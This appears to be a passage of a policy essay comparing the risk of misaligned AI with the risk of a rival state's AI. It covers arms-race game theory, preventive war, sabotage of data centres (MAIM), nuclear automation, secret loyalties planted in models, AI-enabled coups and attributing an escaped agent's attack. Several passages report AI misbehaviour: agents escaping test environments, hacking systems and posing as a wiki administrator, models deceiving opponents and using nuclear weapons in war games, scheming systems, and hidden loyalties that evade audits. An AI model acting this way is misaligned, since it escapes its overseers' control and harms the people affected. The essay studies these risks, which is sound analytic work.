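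Even in a stag hunt, holding back is rational only if a country is confident enough that its rival will do the same. With Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's final numbers, holding back is better if that chance is above one in three. With Katzke and Futerman's numbers (10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for a mutual race and 0 for holding back alone), the threshold is one in nine. These numbers are illustrative, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that only the order of their payoffs matters. But a government cannot tell from the order alone how much trust it needs.

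The leader and its rival may also have different incentives. In the worked example, if the rival slows down, the leader should too, because racing would be worth at most 0.70 even if it made victory certain, while a joint slowdown is worth at least 0.72. But the rival has only a 20 percent chance of being first in a joint slowdown, and could raise this to 50 percent by secretly racing. It would be better off doing so if it valued the leader's safe victory at less than about 0.63. The leader therefore has good reason not to trust its rival to slow down without some way to check.

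### How large a risk would officials accept?

The Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" implied that defeat was worse than the risk of nuclear war. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that similar reasoning could lead officials to tolerate a double-digit percentage chance of losing control of AI.

They contrast this with the first atomic test, which some scientists feared might ignite the atmosphere. The physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable risk at three in a million. A 10 percent risk is about 33,000 times as high. The scientists could also calculate that the risk was below Compton's limit, but nobody can yet make such a calculation for superintelligence. Officials who want to race could choose a low estimate.

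The warning is a prediction, but some company leaders already seem to accept risks of this size. According to *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the danger at 10 percent or more, and their companies still build frontier models.

In the worked example, racing with a 30 percent risk of disaster can be rational, but only by one government's standards. A disaster that killed everyone would also kill people in Brazil and Nigeria, many of whom may care much less whether America or China wins. For those people *v* is closer to 1, and they would want either country to slow down even if the other did not.

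### Is permanent tyranny as bad as extinction?

Past dictatorships have ended through coups, revolts, wars or the deaths of their leaders. Aschenbrenner fears that superintelligence could prevent this, with robot police programmed to obey one ruler and near-perfect lie detection to expose disloyalty. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord counts both extinction and a dystopia with no way out as existential catastrophes, because either would destroy humanity's long-term potential. Someone who thought life under such a regime would be worse than no life at all would give that outcome a value below zero.

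Compton took the opposite view and said it was better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity. Most people under harsh dictatorships still want to live, and their children may see the regime fall. Extinction would also prevent every future life. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit considered this the worst thing about extinction, though the loss matters less if those lives would be miserable. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that extinction may be much worse than a rival's dominance, which would make the case against racing stronger than it appears from their own numbers.

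A rival might win without imposing tyranny on everyone else. Aschenbrenner does not claim to know the Chinese leadership's intentions and allows that it might leave other countries alone. Suppose permanent tyranny is worth 0, the same as extinction, and a rival's victory without it is worth 0.8. In the worked example, racing is then the better choice only if the chance of tyranny after a rival's victory is above about 35 percent.

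Katzke and Futerman warn that the government's own victory could also end in tyranny. If there were a 20 percent chance of this, a safe victory would be worth 0.8 to the government instead of 1, and racing would be rational only if *v* were below 0.42, rather than 0.52.

A permanent tyranny would also need every later generation of its AI systems to stay obedient. If developers learn to make AI that reliable, a country that races is less likely to lose control of its own systems. If they don't, a rival's dictatorship is unlikely to last forever, though it might end with the rival losing control of its AI. So it is hard to believe that permanent tyranny and loss of control are both very likely, unless only the rival knows how to keep its AI obedient.

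## Could fear of a rival's AI start a war?

A government that fears a rival's AI could race, slow down, or attack. It might attack without wanting a war if it believed that its position was about to get much worse.

### Why promises of restraint may not be enough

War destroys lives and wealth, so there is nearly always a settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asked why rational governments sometimes fail to reach one. One reason is that each side has secrets and an incentive to bluff, so both may expect to win. Rendall and colleagues think AI could make this worse, since a country might enter a crisis without knowing that hackers had already compromised its forces. Another is what Fearon called a commitment problem, in which two governments can find a fair settlement but cannot trust each other to keep it.

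Commitment problems are most dangerous when power is about to shift. Suppose countries A and B are competing for influence worth 100 points, of which 10 come this year and 90 in later years. If A went to war today, it would have a 50 percent chance of winning everything, but win or lose, it would lose 15 points to the damage of war. Fighting is worth 35 points to A (0.5 × 100 − 15), so A would accept any settlement worth more.

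Now suppose B is about to build a superintelligence that will cut A's chance of winning a later war to 10 percent. A would lose more in such a war than the 9 points it could expect to win, so B could take everything and A would have to accept it. B may promise to keep sharing, but nobody could enforce the promise. B can hand over only this year's 10 points today, so A does better by attacking now.

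A small shift does not have this effect. If A's chance of winning later fell only to 45 percent, its threat to fight would still be worth 25.5 points. Adding this year's 10 gives 35.5, slightly more than 35. A more destructive war would also remove A's reason to attack. If A lost 60 points by fighting, as it might in a nuclear war, attacking would be worth −10, and even complete subordination would be better.

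Dale Copeland's *The Origins of Major War* (2000) argues that the states that start major wars are usually strong ones that expect a steep decline. Germany had the best army in Europe in 1914, but its leaders feared that Russia would overtake it within a few years. Historians still dispute how much this fear mattered. Governments have also chosen not to attack rising rivals. In 1963 and 1964, American officials discussed attacking China's nuclear facilities, but the United States did not attack, and China tested its first bomb. Israel did bomb an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025, but neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons with which to retaliate.

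A leading state could try to make its promises more believable. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, suggests that the United States could train its AI systems to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block any attempt to build a system without this rule. Delaney doubts that the United States would accept such a strict constraint. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* argues that American assurances about a superintelligence would not reassure Russia.

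### When would leaders attack?

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper by Burdette and Demelash (2025), applies this theory to AGI and concludes that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. Burdette and Demelash think the pressure to attack depends on four things: how leaders expect power to shift, how well an attack would work, how much the attacker would lose, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable anyway (quoted in Clark, 2025, *Import AI 430*). The danger is greatest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and a decisive military advantage, especially if they also think the change will be fast and the first country will keep its lead.

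Burdette and Demelash also find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. This fits Copeland's account of strong states that fear decline. A country that already had AGI would know what AGI could do and might have better weapons for the attack, while a country about to fall behind would have to guess. American leaders could therefore be the ones tempted to strike. Jacob Stokes, a former White House official, has already urged US agencies to work out what intelligence they would need to justify sabotaging or bombing Chinese data centres.

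Rendall and colleagues give good reasons to expect restraint. Many officials still dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might not destroy the rival's programme, and China and the United States both have nuclear weapons. Neither country seems likely to start a war over what looks like ordinary commercial research. But Rendall and colleagues think a government might take the risk if it could see that a rival's AI was going through an intelligence explosion, much as the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba.

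Warning officials about powerful AI could therefore make an attack more likely. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a series of RAND exercises in which participants who thought AGI would give an advantage to the first country to develop it wanted a more aggressive response that bypassed the government's usual procedures. But keeping officials ignorant is not obviously safer. Sarah Kreps, in the same RAND collection as Fearon's essay on nuclear deterrence, thinks a long and ambiguous period before AGI raises the risk of miscalculation.

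### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of attack could keep the peace. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, they propose Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a form of deterrence in which states threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance. The name echoes mutual assured destruction between nuclear powers.

Other states have reason to stop such a bid whether they expect it to succeed or expect the developer to lose control. Hendrycks's example of a trigger is a fleet of thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research. The response would then climb a ladder:

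1. Spies watch the project by recruiting its staff or hacking their devices.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly damage training runs.
3. Open cyberattacks disable data centres or their power supply.
4. Missiles or drones destroy the data centres.
5. If all else fails, the attacker threatens things that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues expect deterrence by sabotage to be stable because frontier AI needs enormous data centres, which are hard to hide and easy to damage. A government has little reason to start a project that it expects a rival to wreck, and the milder steps on the escalation ladder give it a chance to back down. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend making the ladder clear in advance, building data centres away from cities and using the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections.

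That advice conflicts with Burdette and Demelash's suggestion to spread out and harden data centres so that an attack would achieve less, because MAIM needs data centres to stay vulnerable. Seth Baum and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, offer another alternative, in which AI powers coexist because each threatens to retaliate for attacks on its essential AI infrastructure.

### Can a rival see the danger and stop it?

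A nuclear launch is a single event that early-warning systems can usually detect, but AI improves gradually. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney warn of "salami slicing", in which a country advances in steps too small to justify an attack. David Abecassis makes a similar objection in *Refining MAIM*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. A model that is better at programming is usually also better at AI research, so even a company that is not aiming for automated research may approach the red line. The company's own engineers often cannot predict what the next model will be able to do, and foreign spies will know less. Once many AI systems are doing AI research, there may be little time left to respond.

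Inspections would help, but Abecassis points out that the plan is circular. A government is supposed to get inspections by threatening to attack if its rival crosses a red line, but it needs the inspections to know whether the rival has crossed it.

A commenter defending the paper replied under Wildeford and Delaney's article that an intelligence explosion would probably take months and that spies could notice it. Delaney later added that a vague red line can still deter. Nobody knows exactly what a Russian aircraft would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that nobody would shoot. This argument is fairly convincing about deterring reckless behaviour. A vague line does less to prevent an attack by mistake, because a government that guesses wrongly about where the line is may find out only when the sabotage begins.

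Sabotage may also fail to stop the project. Developers track a model's performance closely during training and can return to a saved copy if someone corrupts the model. Abecassis notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached. In two AI role-playing exercises he has seen, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other, slowing progress without stopping it. Michael Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, adds that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues had raised these problems earlier in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025).

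Delaying a project by a few months might still matter if the attacker is close behind. Delaney points out that computing power is currently concentrated in a few places, and that hidden malicious code could make a government afraid to use its own AI for military work. The reply under the earlier article counts stealing a model's weights as a maiming attack, because it narrows the gap between the two countries. But a few months' delay is a weak deterrent if success would make a country permanently safe from every rival. The attacker would then have to threaten wider punishment, which Abecassis considers much more likely to escalate.

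A country under attack can make threats too. The first Trump administration's 2018 nuclear policy left open a nuclear response to severe non-nuclear attacks, and Wildeford and Delaney take this to include a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. If they are right, China would risk nuclear war even with mid-level attacks on the escalation ladder.

Delaney has put rough numbers on the argument, with the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. He gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect a lone American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, a 60 percent chance that it would then carry out attacks that delayed American AI by at least six months, and a 60 percent chance that the United States would then back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives MAIM about a 25 percent chance of working as described. The same figures imply a 17 percent chance that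 China attacks and the United States refuses to back down (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4). The estimates are one researcher's judgement, but they show that a plan meant to prevent war could have a substantial chance of leading to a confrontation.

Abecassis would move the red line much earlier, to the factories that make advanced chips or to large concentrations of computing power. Both are easier to monitor than a model's abilities. But states would then have to give up some useful AI as well as superintelligence.

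### Taiwan's chip factories

Taiwan has the world's most advanced chip factories and makes a large share of its advanced chips. China claims Taiwan as its territory, and the island is one of the most likely places for a war between China and the United States. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to turn into war.

American export controls that stop China from buying Taiwan's best chips reduce what China would lose by destroying or blockading the factories. They also give China more reason to think that the current arrangement favours the United States. However, chips already installed in American data centres would keep working without the factories, so attacking Taiwan would be a poor way to interrupt an intelligence explosion that had already begun. A preventive attack would make more sense years earlier, when the case for war would also be more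 speculative.

A war over Taiwan could start for reasons unrelated to AI and then spread to AI projects. Delaney thinks attacks on American data centres would seem less outlandish once the United States and China were already fighting. The Heritage Foundation (2026) ran an exercise on such a war with 15 academics, officers, congressional staff and other experts, then ran AI simulations based on its findings. It concluded that intense conventional fighting could lead to limited nuclear war, but that this would not automatically escalate further. Like the Intelligence Rising games, the exercise provides little evidence about how likely such a war is.

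### AI and the decision to use nuclear weapons

Fear of a surprise attack also gives governments a reason to automate their nuclear forces. If leaders think an enemy could destroy their missiles or cut their communications within minutes, a system that responds faster than people may look safer. Rendall and colleagues think automation would appeal most to weaker states that are falling further behind.

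The Soviet Union built a partial version of this, known as Perimeter or the "dead hand". Once leaders activated it in a crisis, sensors would check for signs of nuclear explosions and for a loss of contact with Moscow. By most accounts, a small crew in a bunker still had to make the final decision to launch, because Soviet planners had rejected a fully automatic version.

Several nuclear powers have since promised to keep people in control of nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France committed to keeping people in control of every action critical to informing and carrying out a decision to use them. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should control the decision itself. These promises are worth having, but inspectors cannot verify them, and Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep to such a limit.

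A person can also be formally in charge and still depend on AI for the facts. A president with ten minutes to respond might rely on one AI system to detect an attack, another to summarise the warning and a third to list the options. Enemies could try to manipulate any of the three. The Biden-Xi statement would not clearly rule this out. The three-country commitment comes closer because it also covers informing the decision.

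### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have tested how language models themselves make such decisions. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues ran one of the first large studies, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024). In each simulation, eight copies of the same model each led an imaginary country for 14 turns. The simulations started from a calm situation, an invasion or a cyberattack, and the models could choose from 27 actions, ranging from negotiation to nuclear attack.

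All five models tended to escalate, sometimes without warning and even when the scenario began calmly. Nuclear attacks were rare and came mostly from a version of GPT-4 without the later training that makes models safer and more helpful. All five models are now obsolete, and the study had no human players for comparison. Max Lamparth and colleagues later compared language models with 214 national security experts in a fictional US-Chinese crisis. The models and the experts agreed on much of the general approach, but the models could be more aggressive.

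Kenneth Payne of King's College London used newer models in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games against one another as leaders of nuclear powers. On each turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and accidents sometimes made an action more severe than the model had intended.

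At least one model used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for battlefields, in 95 percent of the games. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions. The models deliberately used deception and reasoned at length about their opponents' credibility.

GPT-5.2 was usually restrained in open-ended games, but escalated sharply when it was losing a game with a known final turn. This resembles the logic of preventive war, in which a player that has run out of time expects to gain nothing by waiting.

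The results do not show that a government using these models would start a nuclear war. The models had only the information supplied in the game, nobody died, and the rules rewarded winning territory. The models were also trained on fiction and strategic writing, so they may have been imitating a Cold War leader, as the game seemed to require. The studies are stronger evidence that a model's restraint in one setting is a poor guide to its behaviour in another, which is reason enough to keep models away from launch decisions.

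### How the two threats change the case for an attack

If a rival could make a promise it was unable to break, that would protect a state that fears the rival's intentions but not one that fears the rival will lose control of its AI, because a rival with excellent intentions could still build something that killed everyone. In the example above, suppose A fully trusts B to leave it half of the 100 points. If A values a disaster at −100 and thinks there is a probability *p* that B will lose control, waiting is worth 50 − 150*p*. Attacking is worth 35, so it is the better choice once *p* is above 10 percent. Even if A would lose 60 points by going to war, attacking is better for A once *p* is above 40 percent, although the same war would never have been worth fighting just to avoid subordination.

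This calculation depends on the attack ending the danger for good. Setting back one country can be enough to stop a hostile government's AI, but misaligned AI could come from any capable developer, including one in the attacker's own country. A government that bombed its rival's data centres and continued its own project would remove only part of the risk. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks superintelligence would very probably kill everyone, therefore proposed in 2023 that countries agree to halt frontier development and then "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" if anyone broke the agreement.

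Delaney thinks a Chinese government worried enough to sabotage American AI might also agree to limit its own, which would make an American concession easier. B also has reason to accept such a deal, since a disaster caused by misaligned AI would harm it too. An attack out of fear of misalignment therefore makes most sense when A is convinced that B's system is out of control and B is sure that it is safe.

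## Can the two threats be told apart in practice?

A government deciding whether to attack, bargain or offer help needs to know which threat it faces. The answer is clear enough when a system's builder is also its user and the system plainly obeys or disobeys. Theft, sabotage, alliances and coups can make the answer much less clear.

### A model stolen by a rival

*Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) argues that a government that steals a frontier model's weights is effectively in the position of the model's designers and can retrain the model to serve the government's goals. A little extra training can remove a current model's tendency to refuse harmful requests.

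Whoever steals a model's weights also gets any misalignment in the model, with less protection against it. The weights do not come with the developer's monitoring systems, the engineers who know how the model tends to fail, or the protective instructions and software that the developer adds to its public products. A theft could therefore begin as a problem of rival-state AI and end in loss of control, in a country where the original developer cannot intervene.

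Better security for model weights helps against both threats, because a misaligned system trying to copy itself elsewhere would have to get past many of the same defences as a spy. But strong security is hard to achieve. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note that even the CIA and the US National Security Agency have had severe breaches. Better alignment does not help against theft, since an obedient model is more useful to a thief.

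### A model with a hidden loyalty

According to Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a model has a secret loyalty when someone has intentionally made it advance a particular actor's interests without disclosing this. For example, a foreign intelligence service might tamper with a model that a defence ministry uses for planning, so that its advice is good on everything except one disputed border. The ministry runs the model and could switch it off, but the model's advice on that border advances the foreign service's interests. The model is misaligned from the ministry's and the developer's point of view, but it works as the foreign service intended. If a company insider planted the loyalty, there may be no rival state involved.

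*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) reports that researchers can already train simple secret loyalties into open-weight models, and that these escape audits that look only at a model's inputs and outputs. It also cites a frontier model in public use that regularly consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. That habit may have been unintended, and neither the experiments nor this example shows that a government has planted a secret loyalty in a rival's model.

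A planted loyalty may be easier to find than accidental misalignment because it benefits a specific party. Auditors can list the likely culprits and check whether the model favours them. Tampering with one company's model also leaves other companies' models unaffected, so a ministry can compare the different models' advice. That comparison is less useful against misalignment, which may come from training methods that all the companies share.

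Even if auditors found a hidden loyalty, they might not know who planted it. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* lists a foreign power, a company employee and a misaligned AI system as possible attackers. Some safeguards work without knowing which one is responsible. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) recommends that government agencies treat AI models in sensitive positions as insider risks. An agency can limit what any one employee can see and do without first deciding whether the danger is a spy or a reckless clerk, and it can do the same with a model.

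### A misaligned system that offers its help

The researcher Lukas Gloor has suggested that a misaligned system might offer to help a weaker state. Suppose a system escapes from an American company. It is excellent at hacking and weapons design but has no territory, factories or secure supply of chips. A government that expects a rival to dominate it soon can provide some of these, and the system offers weapons in return.

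When a government strikes a bargain with a misaligned AI system, neither fully controls the other. The system pursues its own goals and helps the government only while the bargain serves those goals. To other countries, this would look like a rival state's AI, with a government they could threaten or negotiate with, but that government might be unable to make the system stop.

Nobody has observed a misaligned AI allying with a state. In the incidents of 2026, agents sought help from other agents, and none is known to have approached a government. But Paul Christiano warned in November that a system working against a company or government could recruit human allies or play people with conflicting goals against each other (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, Steckler (2026) doubts that rogue AI could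 overthrow governments by military force, but an alliance with a state would remove part of the difficulty because the state already has an army.

The government would have good reason to hesitate, because once the system had its own factories it would no longer need a host, and nobody could enforce its promises. A desperate government might still accept. If it expects to have 10 points of influence out of 100 without the deal, 50 if it accepts and the system keeps its word, and none if the system breaks it, then accepting gives it more influence on average whenever the system is more than 20 percent likely, in its view, to keep its word. Stronger states could make the offer less tempting by giving weaker ones less reason to fear domination.

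The developer could also make the system a better offer. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* considers deals with AI systems that secretly work against their developers. Such deals are most likely to help when the system has little chance of taking over, has some basic trust in the developer and wants things the developer can provide fairly easily. A system that trusted no human promises would refuse the developer's offer, but it would also have little reason to trust a foreign government.

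### Leaders who seize power at home

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize power, including in an established democracy. The people staging the coup would control the AI and use it for their own goals at the expense of their fellow citizens. They would not consider it misaligned, and no foreign state would have to be involved.

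Even dictators now depend on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. AI systems that replaced these people could be loyal to the leader alone, openly or in secret. A few executives or officials might also keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them to design weapons or to hack and take over the army's robots. They might not need the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions.

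Fear of a rival state could make a coup easier. In one of Davidson and colleagues' scenarios, a military rushes to replace soldiers with robots because tensions with a rival are rising. The robots are trained to obey both the law and the head of state, but without clear guidance on which comes first, so in some situations they follow illegal orders that could enable a coup.

A coup could also end in loss of control. If the AI systems only pretended to be loyal, the coup's leaders might seize power and then lose it to the systems.

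Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and let no single person direct enough of it to stage a coup. They also want developers to train systems to follow the law and to check those systems for secret loyalties. Some of these measures conflict with ways to slow a race. Merging rival developers, for example, concentrates the most capable AI in fewer hands, so Davidson and colleagues advise against a single central project unless other risks make it necessary. A reader commenting on *AI-enabled coups*, a forum version of the report, adds that leaders might respond to the warning by putting their own allies in charge of AI companies.

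### Does making AI obedient make misuse easier?

Someone who cannot control an AI system cannot use it to carry out a long plan, such as setting up a dictatorship. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung therefore argue that progress on alignment tends to lower the risk of an AI takeover but raise the risk of catastrophic misuse by people.

The philosopher Simon Friederich argued that the second risk follows from the definition of alignment, because a fully aligned AGI does whatever its operators want. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that an AI system could be aligned with the interests of everyone it might harm, rather than those of its owner, which would leave the owner nobody to exploit. They also point out that alignment can be partial. A system might be safe enough not to seize power but not obedient enough to help a tyrant. It might also be obedient enough to help a tyrant and still try to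 seize power, which would make it dangerous in both ways.

In practice, whoever can retrain a system can change whose interests it serves, so the trade-off depends on the method:

- **Training on feedback** rewards a model for following instructions, which makes it more useful to people with bad intentions too. Developers also train it to refuse harmful requests, but users often find ways around this. Anthropic researchers acknowledged in 2022 that their version of the method, in which an AI model supplies the feedback, could make it "easier to train pernicious systems".
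- **Making a system correctable** lets its developers fix its goals or shut it down. It also lets a thief or a coup leader who gains access give it new goals. A system that resists misuse has the opposite weakness, because it might also resist its developers when they try to correct a mistake.
- **Robustness** means that a system keeps behaving as intended in unfamiliar conditions and when users try to trick it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung see no comparably direct way for this to cause a misuse catastrophe. It does make outsiders' tricks less effective, but a system that was robustly loyal to a dictator would be harder for anyone else to subvert.
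- **Limiting a system's goals**, for instance to one task with a clear end, gives it less reason to seek power without making it obey its owner in everything else. The owner can still choose a harmful task.
- **Controls around the model**, such as monitoring and restricted permissions, can catch both a misaligned agent and a malicious user. They offer little protection if the people who run the controls are the ones misusing the system.

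The trade-off therefore does not apply to every approach, and is strongest for methods that give whoever holds the model finer control over what it does. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung expect many political measures to reduce both risks, including less racing, outside testing and clear liability for harm. Publishing a model's weights is harder to judge because it lets independent researchers study safety and stops a few companies from monopolising AI, but also gives attackers a copy they can retrain.

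### An attack on a hospital

Suppose a company in state A is testing an agent's hacking ability. The agent leaves its test environment, breaks into a hospital network in state B and copies patient records. Investigators in B can see which records the intruder took, what tools it used and which rented servers it came through. If it made several requests a second for two days without a break, they may suspect an AI agent. They still would not know who was behind the break-in, because a criminal in a third country could rent the same model or run an open-weight one.

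Names and accounts are poor evidence too. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) describes OpenAI agents that took over an old German-language wiki in May and posed as its administrator. For unknown reasons, they registered a nearly identical username by replacing a Latin "e" with the matching Cyrillic letter. In a different setting, an investigator might have taken that letter for a sign of Russian involvement. OpenAI knew about the episode long before it became public, so a victim may not learn for months that a test took place.

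The agent's behaviour may be a better clue. A spy would look for valuable records and a criminal would probably demand money, but an agent trying to pass a test might search the hospital's computers for a file that exists only in the test. A clever attacker could fake this, but most would have no reason to think of it.

B must then judge A's response. The numbers below are invented. Before hearing from A, officials in B think there is a 60 percent chance that A's government ordered the attack and a 40 percent chance that it was an accident.

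| A's response | Chance of this response if A ordered the attack | Chance if it was an accident | B's new estimate that A ordered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says publicly that a test went wrong | 50% | 80% | 48% |
| Gives B's investigators full access to the records | 5% | 60% | 11% |
| Refuses access | 95% | 40% | 78% |

The last column follows from Bayes' rule. For full access, it is 0.6 × 0.05 divided by (0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.6). A public denial changes little because a guilty government would probably make one too. Access to the records is much more convincing because a guilty government would rarely dare to grant it.

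To persuade B, A would need to hand over the agent's instructions and a complete log of its actions, preferably with copies that an outside body had held since before the attack. B's engineers could also rerun the test to see whether the agent broke out again. A could stop the agent, return the data and help repair the network. But an innocent government might refuse access because the records would reveal the company's hacking tools. Even complete logs would not rule out a hidden loyalty, since someone could have trained the model to attack without an explicit order.

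### What would the law say about A's responsibility?

The International Law Commission's *Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) are the usual statement of the law. A state is not normally responsible for what a private company does unless the company acted on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. In a 1986 case brought by Nicaragua, the International Court of Justice set a high standard for control. The United States had armed, trained and financed the Contra rebels, but the court did not hold it responsible for the rebels' own violations because it had not been shown to control the operations in which they were committed. By that standard, licensing or subsidising an AI company would not make A responsible for the attack.

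The legal position changes if a government laboratory ran the test, as in the UK AI Security Institute's incident in July 2026. A state is responsible for what its officials do, even when they exceed their instructions. No court has decided how this rule applies to an AI agent, though lawyers could treat the agent as a tool of the officials who ran it.

A might also be at fault for failing to act. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the court held Albania responsible for failing to warn ships about mines it must have known were in its waters. States disagree about how far a similar duty binds them in cyberspace. B would have a stronger case if it told A about the agent and A let the agent keep running. A would also become responsible if its government endorsed the attack and adopted it as its own, as Iran did after students seized the American embassy in 1979.

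If state A is responsible, state B may take countermeasures, such as suspending some of its obligations to A, but these may not involve force. If B has blamed the wrong state, its countermeasures are unlawful.

These rules give a government a reason to order attacks through a company and then call them failed tests. They also leave an innocent government with no simple way to prove its innocence. A quick private warning from A would at least reach B's officials before they made up their minds. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) report in *Before the first AI crisis* that US officials announced plans for an AI incident line shortly before the Trump-Xi summit in September.

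### A difference of kind or of degree?

Either someone ordered the attack on the hospital or nobody did, and the answer matters for blame and punishment even if B never finds out. But control is a matter of degree, and a state can order an attack without fully controlling the program that carries it out. In 2017 Russian military intelligence released the malicious program NotPetya against Ukraine but could not keep it to its target. It spread around the world, caused about $10 billion in damage by an American estimate, and even hit the Russian oil company Rosneft.

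People could also lose control without any AI system clearly disobeying or escaping, and without any enemy attacking or planning the result. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that institutions serve people partly because they need people to work and take part. As AI replaces them, people could gradually lose influence as voters and consumers, while companies and governments that refuse to go along lose ground to competitors.

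The two threat models are best treated as the ends of a scale that runs from an AI under a rival state's control to an AI that no one controls, with most mixed cases in between. A government under attack can use this scale before it knows who is to blame, by finding out whether anyone can still stop the system. Threats and bargaining may work if a rival government can stop it, but a rival that can't may need technical help, even if it ordered the attack.

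## What does each threat model ask of developers?

The companies that build frontier models decide how fast to train them, what to test and who gets a copy of the weights. A company that feared only misaligned AI and one that feared only a rival state's AI would agree on some of these decisions but not on others:

| Decision | If the main fear is a misaligned system | If the main fear is a rival state's AI |
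|---|---|---|
| Pace of training | Slow down whenever safety work falls behind | Stay ahead, and slow down only as far as the lead allows |
| Alignment research | The first priority | Enough to make the company's own systems reliable |
| Testing before internal use | Essential, because a model can do harm before its release | Useful for finding sabotage, but long tests use up the lead |
| Testing before release | Look for deception and power-seeking | Look for abilities that a hostile government could use |
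| Security of weights | Keeps a model from copying itself elsewhere | Keeps spies from taking the finished model |
| Open-weight release | Avoid it for the most capable models, because nobody can recall them | Avoid it if your country is ahead; it may help if your country is behind |
| Military contracts | Refuse uses in which a malfunction could kill people | Accept them, so that your country's forces are not outmatched |
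| Sharing safety findings with foreign labs | Share widely, because any lab's failure could harm everyone | Share only what will not strengthen the rival |

### Security and testing

Both threat models justify heavy spending on securing model weights. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei called for laws requiring AI companies to meet strong security standards for their weights and to regularly hire people to try to break in.

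The same essay proposed that outside testers examine the largest models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block a model that failed, much as aviation regulators can ground an unsafe aircraft. People who fear either threat could support this, because a hostile state might use a model for cyberattacks or biological weapons, and a misaligned system might cause a loss of control.

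The two threat models are more likely to differ on when developers should test. Outsiders first get access to a model at its release, so that is the natural time to check what a hostile government could do with it. But a misaligned model can do harm as soon as its developer starts using it. OpenAI never planned to release the main model in the Hugging Face attack, so a rule requiring tests before release would not have covered it.

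By November Amodei wanted the government to be able to block training and internal use too. Lifland (2026) responds in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He sees "many huge problems" with this power but still supports it, because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the public risks of their own work.

### Sharing safety findings

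A company that fears misaligned AI wants every lab to know how to prevent a disaster, while one that fears a rival state worries that sharing safety research will make the rival's AI more useful. This conflict is smaller than it looks. In the worked example of a race between two governments, racing was worth 0.56 + 0.14*v*, where *v* is the value a government places on a safe win by its rival. If the government shares findings that cut the rival's risk of losing control from 30 to 10 percent, racing is worth 0.56 + 0.18*v*, which is higher for any *v* above 0.

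Sharing therefore does harm only if the rival's victory would be worse than a disaster, or if the findings also help the rival win. If the findings raised the rival's chance of winning from 20 to 25 percent, sharing would be worthwhile only if *v* were above about 0.41.

A company can ask whether each finding would speed up the rival. A report on how agents broke out of a test environment probably would not. A training method that makes models better at following instructions might, because it would improve the rival's products and weapons.

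### The case for and against open weights

If researchers find a dangerous tendency in a model that runs only on its developer's computers, the developer can withdraw it, but nobody can withdraw an open-weight model. Users can also remove an open-weight model's safeguards.

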